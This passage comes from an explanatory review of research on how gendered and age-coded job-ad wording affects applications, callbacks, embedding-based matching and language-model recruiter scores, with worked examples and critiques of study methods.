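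As Burn and colleagues summarize the results, "gender-mismatched" applications increased, from women for jobs that had asked for men and from men for jobs that had asked for women. Callbacks to these applicants also increased, so employers had not treated every request as a strict rule, and the requests had kept away some people they were willing to consider.

Burn and colleagues also describe a study by Card, Colella and Lalive in Austria, where the government told employers and newspapers that gender preferences in job postings were illegal. Employers then stated fewer preferences. They also hired more women for jobs where they would probably have stated a preference for men, and vice versa.

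Explicit gender or age requests in job postings distort a platform's application records. A woman who sees that an employer wants a man may not apply, even if she is qualified and interested. A model trained on those records may treat her absence as a sign of a poor match. It may continue to do so after the platform deletes the request, until newer applications outweigh the old ones.

### Age-coded wording and older applicants

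In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn and colleagues tested whether age-coded wording deters real job seekers. From January 2021 they posted fictitious jobs for administrative assistants, shop workers and security guards in 14 US cities. Each job in each city had six versions. One was neutral, three each had one phrase related to a stereotype about communication, physical ability or technology, and one had all three phrases. The sixth had three phrases based on AARP's warnings, such as "digital native". They estimated applicants' ages from their CVs, mainly from the year they finished high school.

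The experiment drew 2,646 applicants. Those who applied to the neutral postings had an average age of 32.7, and 20.0% were over 40. The table shows the estimated difference for each of the other versions.

| Wording | Average age | Share over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication phrase | −2.7 years | −7.5 points |
| Physical phrase | −1.9 years | −8.3 points |
| Technology phrase | −1.9 years | −4.1 points |
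| All three phrases | −2.5 years | −11.7 points |
| Three AARP phrases | −4.6 years | −15.6 points |

The effects of the single phrases are uncertain. When Burn and colleagues compared each with the neutral version, none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The results for the two versions with three phrases are stronger.

People in the survey about ageist language saw no bias in the phrase asking for good communication, yet in the experiment it lowered the average age at least as much as the lifting and software phrases did. It is unclear whether people respond to wording they wouldn't call ageist or the estimate is partly noise.

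The size of the overall effect depends on whether postings or applicants are counted equally. The table counts every posting equally, however many applicants it attracted. By that method, age-coded wording of any kind lowered the share of applicants over 40 by 9.4 percentage points. When Burn and colleagues counted every applicant equally, the share fell by 4.4 points, from 20.0% to 15.6%. That is still a fall of more than a fifth, and it is a better guide to how many people the wording affected.

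Burn and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. A person applies if the value of the job, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is greater than the cost of applying. For older people, that chance falls as the wording becomes more age-stereotyped:

$$b(S)=b\,e^{-\eta S},\qquad P(\text{apply})=\Phi\left(-\frac{c}{b(S)}\right)$$

Here *S* is the amount of stereotyped wording, *b* is the chance of an offer without it, *η* is how quickly that chance falls as *S* rises, and *c* is the cost of applying. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, used because the model assumes that the value people place on a job follows a bell curve. To take invented numbers, if *c* is 0.1 and an older person expects a 20% chance of an offer, the probability of applying is 31%. If the wording lowers the expected chance to 16%, the probability of applying falls to 27%, even though the person likes the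 job just as much.

Younger people's applications also fell, by about half as much as older people's, although the model assumes that the wording has no effect on younger people. Burn and colleagues point out that the phrases also tended to require more skill.

A lack of skills does not seem to explain why older people stayed away from the stereotyped postings. Burn and colleagues found little or no decline with age in the language CVs used about the relevant skills. If less skilled older people had dropped out, those who answered the stereotyped postings would have been more skilled than those who answered the neutral ones, but they were not. However, CVs are an imperfect measure of physical ability.

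The results may not apply to other jobs or times. All three jobs were relatively low-skilled, and very few applicants were over 65. *Age Discrimination and Age Stereotypes in Job Ads* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence that the effect was weaker where unemployment was higher, perhaps because people there could not be as selective.

Swift and Drury (2025), in *Age wording in job advertisements sustains age inequality through selection*, found much weaker effects on job seekers. They asked 93 people whether 95 descriptions from real postings were typical of workers aged 30 and under, 50 and over, or both. Participants judged only 11 typical of younger workers and 7 typical of older workers. The researchers then wrote three postings for a human resources officer, one with "younger" words such as "energetic", one with "older" words such as "loyal", and one with words that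 fit both groups.

In the first experiment, 174 people rated the postings. Younger people did not prefer the "younger" posting, and older people did not prefer the "older" one. The second experiment, with 138 people, also found no such preferences in ratings of appeal. When people ranked the jobs by how likely they were to apply, those aged 50 and over put the "older" posting first on average and the "younger" one last, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). People aged 30 and under had no clear preference.

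Even this ranking may not be about age. The "older" posting also promised a "comfortable work environment" with little supervision, which could appeal to anyone. People aged 31 to 49 preferred it even more clearly than those over 50 did. Many participants also thought that the "older" posting was aimed at people in their thirties. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that the words attracted people by age, but they are too small to rule out an effect like the one in *Help Really Wanted?*

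### Whether age-coded wording predicts callbacks

Some platforms also learn from recruiters, so it matters whether employers who use age-coded wording respond differently to older applicants. *Older Workers Need Not Apply?* (Burn, Button and colleagues, 2020) examined this using data from an earlier experiment, which sent real employers 40,223 applications from fictitious applicants for 13,371 jobs in 12 US cities. Each employer received one application from an applicant aged about 30 and two from applicants aged about 50 or 65.

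Burn, Button and colleagues matched the callbacks to the text of 11,420 postings. They counted a case as discrimination if the employer called back only the younger applicant, which happened in 11% of comparisons. Employers called back only the older applicant in 7%. They scored each posting by the 95th percentile of its phrases' similarity to a stereotype, which reflects its most stereotyped language without relying on a single extreme phrase.

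Language about physical ability in job postings predicted discrimination against men of about 50. For janitor jobs, the discrimination rate averaged 9.6% and was 3.8 points higher when a posting scored one standard deviation above average for this language. For retail jobs, the increase was 3.2 points. But language related to being careful, a positive stereotype of older workers, predicted a rate 4.2 points lower for men of this age in janitor jobs.

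The pattern was much weaker for women. No stereotype predicted discrimination against women of about 50. For women of about 65, language about dependability predicted slightly less discrimination in administrative jobs, and language about personality predicted less in retail. In retail, older women faced more discrimination than older men did (14.0% against 10.2%), but the wording of the postings was a poor guide to which employers discriminated.

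Burn, Button and colleagues report 16 significant links, 11 of them for men of about 50. They tested roughly 14 stereotypes in each of ten combinations of age, gender and job, so about seven links would probably appear by chance. At least one link probably reflects a flaw in the method, because the score for "memory" may have picked up postings that mention computers. The study does not show that rewriting a posting would change an employer's decisions, since the wording may only reflect what the employer already thinks.

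Swift and Drury did vary the wording, and found a clearer effect on people choosing candidates than on job seekers. Participants picked one of three short profiles for each posting. For the "younger" posting, 59% chose the profile with "younger" traits in the first experiment and 56% in the second. For the "older" posting, 40% and 60%, respectively, chose the "older" profile. The profiles gave no ages, and the participants were not professional recruiters. But the result suggests how wording could influence recruiters' choices, which a platform may then use as training data.

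Job-ad wording that deters older people from applying can add to the effect of discrimination against those who do apply. Burn and colleagues calculated both effects for a pool of applicants in which 20% were over 40, treating a callback as a hire. The lower callback rate for older applicants would reduce their share of hires to 15.6%, the deterrent effect of wording would reduce it to 16.3%, and both together would reduce it to 12.6%. This is a rough calculation from two separate experiments, but it shows that hiring can be unfair even when employers treat all applicants equally, because the wording has already deterred some older people from applying.

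### A worked example of the feedback loop

A difference in applications can grow, as in this example with invented numbers. A platform shows a posting to 100 men and 100 women, and 20 men and 15 women apply. Women are 15 of the 35 applicants, or 43%. The platform then divides the next 200 views in proportion to applications, which gives about 114 to men and 86 to women. If men still apply at a rate of 20% and women at 15%, about 23 men and 13 women apply, and women's share falls to 36%. The table continues the example for two more rounds.

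| Round | Views by men | Views by women | Men applying | Women applying | Women's share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 43% |
| 2 | 114 | 86 | 22.9 | 12.9 | 36% |
| 3 | 128 | 72 | 25.6 | 10.8 | 30% |
| 4 | 141 | 59 | 28.1 | 8.9 | 24% |

Women who see the posting are just as likely to apply in round 4 as in round 1, but far fewer see it. Total applications rise from 35 to 37, so the recommendations would appear to have improved on a platform that measures success by applications.

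The ratio of women to men among applicants after *t* rounds is:

$$\frac{W_t}{M_t}=\left(\frac{r_W}{r_M}\right)^t$$

The application rates of women and men are *r<sub>W</sub>* and *r<sub>M</sub>*. In the example, 15% divided by 20% is 0.75, so the ratio shrinks by a quarter each round. The speed of the drift therefore depends heavily on the size of the original effect. If the 0.3% difference in Castilla and Rho's study is relative, it corresponds to a ratio of 0.997, and the loop would take about 96 rounds to produce the gap that the example reaches after one.

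The effect of age-coded wording in *Help Really Wanted?* is much closer to the example. The share of applicants over 40 fell from 20.0% to 15.6%, so the ratio of older to younger applicants fell by about 26%. The experiment did not involve a recommendation system, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow on a real platform. Audits of live job boards can help answer that.

The example assumes that the platform can distinguish women from men, directly or through proxies, that it responds only to the number of applications, and that application rates never change. In reality, the extra views may go to men who are less interested, which would lower men's application rate and slow the drift. The drift would stop if men's and women's rates became equal.

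The platform's own rules can also stop it, although a gap remains. If the platform divided views by application rate instead of the number of applications, women would get 43% of the views in every later round, and their share of applicants would stay at 36%. If it divided half of the views equally and the other half by the number of applications, women's share of applicants would also settle at about 36%.

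Rewriting the posting alone would not undo the drift. If new wording made women and men equally likely to apply from round 2 onward, women would still get only 43% of the views, because the platform would be using the applications from round 1. Women would then make up 43% of the new applicants, and the platform would give them 43% of the views again. To restore equal exposure, the platform would also have to discount the old applications or change how it divides the views.

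## How text-similarity models carry the signal into a score

Exposure can also be unequal before anyone has applied for a job, when the platform can only compare the text of a new profile with the text of postings. Wording can affect this comparison through shared words or different words with related meanings.

### Matching by shared words

The simplest method counts shared keywords. In the version in *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026), the software advances a candidate if the CV contains enough of the posting's keywords:

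$$|K_c\cap K_j|\ge\kappa$$

*K<sub>j</sub>* is the set of keywords from the posting, *K<sub>c</sub>* is the set of terms in the CV, and *κ* is the minimum number of terms the two sets must share.

Suppose the software takes five keywords from the regional sales posting: "sales", "regional", "pricing", "competitive" and "decisive". Two applicants' CVs both contain the first three, which describe the work. One applicant also describes himself as "decisive", and the other describes herself as "empathetic". If a CV needs at least four keywords to pass, he passes and she doesn't. If the software used only the words about the work, they would get the same result.

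Many systems also weight the words. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight if it appears often in one text but in few others. A common version is:

$$\text{weight}=n\times\ln\left(\frac{N}{N_w}\right)$$

Here *n* is how often the word appears in the text, *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and *N<sub>w</sub>* is the number of those texts that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 postings, a word found in 500 of them has a multiplier of 0.69, while a word found in only 10 has a multiplier of 4.61. A rare adjective such as "decisive" can therefore count for more than a common word such as "sales".

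A keyword model has no information about which words people associate with men, so it produces a gender gap only if women and men use different words in their CVs. An embedding model can produce a gap even when a posting and a CV share no gender-coded words.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for sales skill and one for association with men (positive) or women (negative). An agentic posting and a man's CV are both at (0.98, 0.20), and an equally skilled woman's CV is at (0.98, −0.20). The table shows each CV's cosine similarity to this posting and to a neutral one.

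| Posting | Man's CV | Woman's CV | Either CV with the gender number set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (0.98, 0.20) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Neutral (1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With the agentic posting, the man scores 0.08 higher, although the two candidates have the same skill. The gap disappears if the employer makes the posting neutral or if the CVs carry no gender signal.

A gap of this size can put a less suitable candidate first. Suppose a third number represents experience unrelated to sales, and it is 0 for both postings and the woman's CV. Another man's CV, at (0.91, 0.20, 0.36), is less relevant than hers. He still scores higher with the agentic posting, by 0.93 to 0.92, but she scores higher with the neutral posting, by 0.98 to 0.91.

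The same reasoning applies to embeddings of any length. If every embedding has a length of 1, cosine similarity is just the sum of the products of matching numbers. The effect of wording, *D*, which compares the change in women's scores with the change in men's, is then:

$$D=(p_B-p_A)\cdot(\bar w-\bar m)$$

The first bracket is the change in the posting's embedding between versions A and B. The second is the difference between the average embeddings of women's and men's CVs. *D* is zero if either bracket is zero or if the two vectors are at right angles. In the two-number example, changing the posting from agentic to neutral gives a *D* of 0.08.

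Real embeddings have no number labeled "gender". In *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, Uriot (2024) looked for a gender direction by subtracting the embeddings of paired words such as "he" and "she" and finding what the differences had in common. Some debiasing methods try to remove such a direction.

### Why an association is not a ranking

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, tests whether an embedding model associates a group of words more closely with men or with women. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in 2017, modeling it on a psychological test of people's implicit associations. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) describes a typical result, in which career words were closer to male names and family words to female names.

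To apply the test to posting language, let *X* be a list of agentic words, *Y* a list of communal words, *A* a list of male words and *B* a list of female words. For each word *w* in *X* or *Y*, the test calculates how much closer it is to the male words than to the female words:

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

It then compares the two lists and divides by the standard deviation of *s* over all their words:

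$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

In an invented example, *s* is 0.08 for "competitive", 0.06 for "decisive", −0.04 for "supportive" and −0.06 for "caring". The averages are 0.07 and −0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.06, and *d* is 1.97, close to its maximum of 2. If all four associations were ten times weaker, *d* would still be 1.97. A high *d* means that the two lists separate cleanly, even if the difference between them is too small to affect a ranking.

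*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that a large effect size may also come from how the embeddings happen to be distributed. To check for this, researchers repeatedly shuffle the words between *X* and *Y* and count how often the difference is at least as large as the original. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

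The test's bigger limitation is that it covers only part of the formula for *D*. It can show that "competitive" is associated more with men, but not how much the word moves the embedding of a posting several hundred words long. It also leaves out the candidates. Even if the model scores men higher, their ranking changes only if the difference is larger than the gap in score to the next candidate. Association tests on agentic and communal postings, covered in the next section, at least use the postings themselves.

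### Five recommenders for computer science jobs

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Gender Bias in Computer Science Job Advertisements*, Dutta (2025) tested actual lists of recommendations. Dutta collected 469,967 English-language LinkedIn postings for computer science jobs, published in alternate years from 2014 to 2024, and used word lists to label them masculine-coded, feminine-coded or neutral. A language model then wrote 16,000 CVs, half for men and half for women.

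Five content-based recommenders chose the 10 postings most similar to each CV. One used TF-IDF, and the other four used Word2Vec, an older method that learns a word's embedding from the words around it. Dutta trained Word2Vec in two ways, CBOW and skip-gram, each with and without two-word phrases. The table shows the share of recommended postings that were feminine-coded.

| Recommender | Men's CVs | Women's CVs | Gap (points) |
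|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 82.7% | 86.3% | 3.6 |
| CBOW | 40.2% | 44.5% | 4.3 |
| CBOW with phrases | 39.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Skip-gram | 44.5% | 48.4% | 3.9 |
| Skip-gram with phrases | 40.8% | 44.2% | 3.4 |

The choice of model strongly affected which postings people saw but barely changed the gap between women and men. TF-IDF mostly recommended feminine-coded postings to everyone, although masculine-coded postings outnumbered them in every year of the data. Dutta suggests that TF-IDF overfitted the style of the synthetic CVs.

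Dutta also calculated the difference in the average number of times each of the two kinds of posting appeared in people's lists. This difference was 71.2 for TF-IDF and between 0.96 and 1.74 for the other models. Dutta treats 1 as the ideal, but a difference of 0 would be parity. Skip-gram has the best result by either standard.

The figure of 71.2 is probably an average over only the postings that appeared in at least one list. It cannot cover all the postings, because the 16,000 CVs received 160,000 recommendations, or about 0.34 per posting. If the average does leave out postings that were never recommended, TF-IDF was recommending a small set of feminine-coded postings repeatedly.

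The gap of about 4 points is not clear evidence that the models responded to gender. Dutta's prompts specified "self-promoting and confident words" for men's CVs and "communal and involved words" for women's, based on research into how men and women write. The CVs had sections only for a summary, skills, experience and education, so the gap shows that communal CVs matched feminine-coded postings slightly more often. A man who wrote that way would probably get similar results. The contrast in style may also have been weak, since the sample CV for a woman includes "spearheaded" and "driving innovation".

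### Masculine and feminine job titles

In languages with grammatical gender, a job title can reveal a candidate's gender. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested five multilingual embedding models in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Each model ranked the same list of job titles twice, once by similarity to the masculine form of a title and once by similarity to the feminine form, such as *abogado* and *abogada* (lawyer). If gender made no difference, the two rankings would be identical.

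They compared the rankings with a measure called rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{n_1}{1}+\frac{n_2}{2}+\dots+\frac{n_k}{k}\right)$$

Here *n<sub>1</sub>* is the number of titles that the two rankings share in first place, *n<sub>2</sub>* is the number they share in the top two, and so on up to *n<sub>k</sub>*, where *k* is the length of the full list. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, the fractions are 0/1, 2/2 and 3/3, and their average is 0.67.

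Scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 when the list contained masculine titles, and from 0.83 to 0.95 when it contained feminine ones. García-Sardiña and colleagues give 0.5 as the lowest possible score, for a list compared with its reverse. But under their formula, a long list scores about 0.31 against its reverse, and two random orders of it score about 0.5. The rankings were therefore much more alike than random orders would be, but they could still differ greatly at the top. The formula gives every depth the same weight, so on a list of more than 2,000 titles the first 10 depths make up less than 0.5% of the score.

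One of the models returned different job titles for the masculine and feminine Spanish words for "lawyer". For the masculine *abogado*, it ranked *abogado* first, and only two of the top 20 titles contained a word for "associate" or "assistant". For the feminine *abogada*, it ranked "associate lawyer" first, eight of the top 20 were for associates, assistants or interns, and one was "town planner". García-Sardiña and colleagues chose this example because it had the lowest overlap between masculine and feminine results in Spanish for that model, so it is a worst case.

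Part of the difference may come from matching grammatical forms, since the list for this example contained masculine titles. In Spanish, all five models found relevant titles better with masculine queries when the list was masculine, and four of the five did better with feminine queries when the list was feminine. An employer's choice of title could therefore slightly favor candidates who use the same form. In German, however, four of the five models did better with masculine queries even when the list was feminine. The researchers corrected only the Spanish translations by hand, so some of the German results may reflect translation errors.

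In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) at Malt, a platform for freelancers, extended this kind of test to whole profiles. They used 200 synthetic project briefs as the job postings. They also made a second version of each of 669 synthetic profiles, changing only the gendered language. In French, for example, *un consultant expérimenté* became *une consultante expérimentée*. Eleven embedding models ranked each version against the same competitors.

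In English and Dutch, the change moved profiles by less than half a position on average, and never into or out of the top 10. In French, Spanish and German, it often moved them into or out of the top 10. The worst results came from E5, a family of embedding models that García-Sardiña and colleagues also tested. With the base version of E5 in French, when at least one version of a profile reached the top 10, both did only 20% of the time. The shifts almost always favored the masculine version.

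Arctic Embed 2, the model that ranked candidates most accurately, had little consistent preference for either gender. But its rankings were still unstable. In Spanish, the masculine and feminine versions both made the top 10 only 53% of the time. A person could lose a place because of grammatical gender, even though women as a group were not at much of a disadvantage.

The English result is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. English profiles contain few gendered words, so the two versions differed by only a few pronouns, and Jouanneau and colleagues did not vary names or career histories. They also kept the briefs fixed, so the test measures the effect of the candidate's gender, not the effect of the posting's wording.

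### Yadav's audit of biographies

English texts about women and men can differ in content and style. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) examined how six embedding models represent these differences. The main test used 99,000 real biographies of people in 28 professions. For each profession, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between the men's biographies and the women's, and treated lower similarity as a sign of more gender bias.

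Yadav's first analysis treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, which gave up to 290 million observations for a single profession. This is an easy statistical error to make with embeddings. The pairs are not independent because 100 men and 100 women make 10,000 pairs from only 200 people, and one unusual biography affects 100 pairs. The error made a difference of only 0.0046 between two models appear overwhelmingly significant.

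To fix this, Yadav gave each model one score per profession and compared the models across the 28 professions. Each profession's margin of error came from resampling people rather than pairs. Dutta's top-10 results have a milder version of the same problem, because the 10 postings recommended for one CV are not independent. But Dutta also found a significant difference when counting only the top recommendation for each CV.

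Yadav's main finding is that knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, lowered the similarity scores between men's and women's biographies. The average fell from 0.776 for the base version of E5 to 0.599 after distillation, with declines in all 28 professions. Training the same base model to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant lowered the average by only 0.012, which was not statistically significant.

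This result did not hold up when Yadav re-centered the embeddings by subtracting their average, or removed the main directions in which they varied. The difference between the distilled and base models was then unstable and sometimes reversed. Embeddings often point in roughly the same direction, which makes all their cosine similarities high, and re-centering can change those similarities sharply. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

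Distillation may therefore have made all the biographies less similar to one another, rather than separating women's from men's. One way to check is to measure whether the similarity between two men's biographies, or between two women's, fell by as much.

Yadav argues that a second test supports the finding. On StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical endings, both distilled models had a small but significant preference for stereotypes about professions. The results for gender were less clear. The distilled base model's score of 0.0132 was significant, but the 0.0142 scored by the base model trained to classify pairs was not. Yadav also suggests that distillation copies subtle associations from the teacher. But the teacher was the same base E5 model that Yadav used for comparison, so copying alone would not make the student more biased than the base.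 The evidence is too weak to justify avoiding distillation.

Yadav tested biographies rather than job postings and did not measure rankings. Biographies can help estimate the difference between women's and men's texts in the formula for *D*, but they don't show how a posting's embedding changes when an employer rewrites it.

### How a test for age would work

No published test appears to isolate the effect of age on an embedding-based ranking, though association tests do cover age. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) found age stereotypes in public word embeddings, and Uriot tested 19 newer models for associations with gender, age and wealth. Models that did better on a general benchmark tended to have stronger biases across these three attributes. Neither study ranked candidates for jobs.

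The closest test is *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They took 100 synthetic CVs for each of five jobs and made nine versions of each CV with different personal traits, five of which described an older candidate. An embedding model then ranked the CVs by cosine similarity with the job description. The version for an older woman with a disability changed rank the most, by an average of 5.3 places out of 100, but every other version moved by an average of at least 4.3.

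This design cannot isolate age, because every "older" version also changed at least one other trait. Even the two most similar versions differed in the candidate's languages as well as age. Yashwant and colleagues also ranked each version only against CVs with the same traits, so an equal penalty for every older candidate would not have changed the rankings. Average scores rose slightly for all nine versions. Before the ranking, a language model had reduced each CV to fields such as role, skills and education, which may have removed much of the age signal.

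A better test would change a candidate's age without changing their experience, which Zhang and Kuhn's profiles did not do. Researchers could use pairs of CVs that list only the past 10 years of work, with the same jobs and skills but different graduation years, such as 2014 and 1994. In countries where CVs often include a date of birth, they could change that instead. They would also need a control that changes a number unrelated to age, such as a house number, because any edit can move an embedding slightly.

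To measure the effect of wording, the researchers would compare both versions with a neutral posting and with one that asks for a "digital native", keeping the competing CVs the same. Suppose the older version's score falls from 0.80 to 0.74 and the younger version's from 0.81 to 0.79. *D* is then −0.06 − (−0.02), or −0.04, so the phrase lowers the older version's score by 0.04 more than the younger version's. The researchers would repeat this with many CVs and postings and check whether the candidates' ranks changed. They would resample whole CVs and postings rather than pairs to avoid Yadav's original error.

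A third version of the CV could list 30 years of work instead of 10. If this were the only version whose score fell when the posting included the word "junior", the model would be responding to the length of the career rather than to the graduation year.

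## How language models respond to wording when they score a match

An embedding model scores a match with a formula, so researchers can work out how a posting's wording and a candidate's gender combine to affect the score. A language model processes the posting and the profile together, and no simple formula describes how it scores them. Researchers have to change both the wording and the candidate and compare the scores. Most tests of language models in hiring change only the candidate.

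### An experiment with agentic and communal postings

Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, changed both. They used 40 synthetic postings, 20 agentic and 20 communal. A language model wrote the drafts, and Kitahara edited them and checked their vocabulary against the word lists by Gaucher and colleagues. One agentic posting is for a field engineer who is "assertive with contractors". A communal one is for a library assistant who will offer "considerate help with research".

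Six small open-weight models (3 to 8 billion parameters), which anyone can download and run, acted as recruiters. Each model rated every posting twice, once for a woman and once for a man, from 1 to 10 on how strongly it would recommend the job to that person. The profile gave only the candidate's gender and said that the candidate was looking for a new job. This tests job recommendation, and the results might differ if the models rated applicants for a job.

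With agentic wording, women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85, compared with 7.53 and 7.11 with communal wording. The larger gap, under communal wording, favored women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern an "agentic language" penalty for women, which describes only the smaller gap.

The experiment had no neutral postings, which would help to show where the change comes from. If women averaged about 7.5 with neutral wording, agentic words would be lowering their scores, and "penalty" would be the right term. If they averaged about 6.7, communal words would be raising their scores.

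### Whether women and men really responded differently

*D* is 0.56 for these scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the change for women and the change for men separately but did not test *D*, although their data would allow it. Each model scored every posting for both a woman and a man, so subtracting the man's score from the woman's gives a gender gap for that posting. Averaging the gap over the six models leaves 40 numbers, 20 for each wording, and *D* is the difference between the average gaps for the two wordings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran a similar test in an experiment on race, to see whether the gap between women and men varied by race.

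Averaging over the models would also solve a problem similar to the one in Yadav's first analysis. The main tests treat the 120 scores in each group as independent, but they come from six models scoring the same 20 postings, so one unusual posting counts six times. The p-value for women (0.00007) therefore probably overstates the evidence.

The results for single models avoid this problem because each posting counts only once. Women's scores changed significantly in three of the six models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi 3. This is better evidence that wording affected women's scores, though it does not show that men's scores changed less.

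The two sets also advertise different jobs, and some of the jobs in the agentic set, such as regional director and corporate lawyer, are more senior. A candidate with no stated background is a poor match for a senior job, which could explain why both women and men scored higher with the communal postings. That part of the change cancels out in *D*, but *D* would still include the effect of a stereotype that women are less suited to construction, another field in the agentic set.

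### Titles, descriptions and the job-seeker role

Kitahara and Yamaguchi repeated the recruiter test with only the titles and then with only the descriptions to find out which part of the posting mattered. They also had the models play female and male job seekers and rate those job seekers' interest in each job. The table shows how much scores rose or fell from agentic to communal postings.

| Test | Change for women | Change for men | *D* |
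|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, full posting | +0.82 | +0.26 | 0.56 |
| Recruiter, description only | +0.69 | +0.28 | 0.41 |
| Job seeker, full posting | +0.12 | −0.23 | 0.35 |

With titles alone, neither women's nor men's scores changed significantly. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that the wording of the description causes the effect. The title test is evidence against occupation alone explaining the effect, because titles like "Construction Project Manager" and "Early Childhood Assistant" make the job clear enough. But the descriptions also reveal the job. One begins "Supervise a plant floor" and another "Care for young children", so removing the titles did not isolate the effect of style. A cleaner test would describe the same job in both styles. In their race experiment, Kitahara and Yamaguchi kept the job title the same within each pair of postings.

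In the job-seeker role, the effect on women almost disappeared. Their average interest was 8.35 for agentic postings and 8.47 for communal ones. Men's interest was higher for agentic postings (8.46) than for communal ones (8.22), and this difference was significant after adjusting for each model's average score. *D* was therefore still 0.35, more than half its value in the recruiter role. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that safety training suppresses stereotypes more when a model answers in the first person than when it judges someone else, but they did not test this. These ratings also don't show how real job seekers behave, since a model doesn't need an income and spends no time or effort applying.

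Kitahara and Yamaguchi also ran the association test on the postings, using two embedding models. Agentic postings were closer than communal ones to words such as "he" and "son", with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. The effect sizes for the titles alone were 1.42 and 1.45, but the titles made no significant difference in the recruiter test. The comparison is indirect because different models scored the candidates, but it is a good example of a strong association without a significant effect on scores.

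The profile's explicit gender label probably made the effect larger, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge. A real CV would give the model past jobs and skills to consider, and might suggest gender only through a name. The experiment shows that small language models can respond to wording differently for women and men, but not how many places a real candidate or job would move in a ranking.

### A choice between Mr. X and Ms. X

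Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also told models little about the candidates except their gender, but they used real postings, the 332,044 from India's government job site. For each posting, six open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had to choose whether to call Mr. X or Ms. X, who had the same skills and background, for an interview.

The results depended heavily on which name came first in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the woman, excluding the few times it refused to choose.

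| Model | Mr. X first | Ms. X first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most models tend to favor men, especially for better-paid jobs. In their main results, where Mr. X is listed first, three of the six models still chose women more often. When the results for both name orders are averaged, only Qwen and Llama 3.1 favored men. Ministral nearly always chose the first name, so it had almost no overall preference for either gender.

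A forced choice can also exaggerate a small preference. If a model gives "Mr." a probability of 51% for every posting and always returns the more likely answer, women receive no callbacks. A platform that ranked people by those probabilities would see a gap of only two percentage points between men and women.

### How models treat explicit requests

The models usually followed an employer's request for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 chose the man for 87.0% of the postings that asked for men, and the woman for 90.2% of those that asked for women. Since a model that ignored the posting would also be right about half the time, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi measured compliance with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

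$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of choices that match the request, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Llama 3.1's choices matched the request about 89% of the time, and chance would give about 50%, so its kappa is 0.77. Kappa for the other models ranged from 0.55 for Granite to 0.92 for Ministral.

Ministral's high score means an explicit request could override its tendency to choose the first name. When Mr. X was listed first, it chose the woman for 1.4% of all postings, compared with the 1.0% of postings that asked for a woman. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi note that it tended to recommend women only when the employer had asked for one. A model that appears to ignore gender in ordinary postings can still carry out an employer's discriminatory request.

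### Which words go with which choice

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined how a posting's language related to the probability that Llama 3.1, whose results hardly changed with the order of the names, would choose a woman. The probability was 7.6 percentage points higher for postings that mentioned career counseling skills and 5.6 points higher for those that mentioned writing skills. It was between 1.6 and 4.5 points lower for postings that mentioned skills such as web development, accounting and, more surprisingly, cooking.

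The researchers also scored postings with a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The table shows how much the probability of choosing a woman changed when a posting scored one standard deviation higher in a category.

| Category | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| References to women | +4.1 |
| Communication | +1.2 |
| Helping others | +0.7 |
| Power | −0.6 |
| Technology | −1.1 |
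| Money | −1.3 |
| References to men | −2.0 |

The links mostly ran in the usual stereotypical directions, but they were much weaker for agentic and communal language than for direct references to gender. Individual words followed a similar pattern, with "empathy" and flexible schedules linked to women, and "aggression" and night shifts linked to men.

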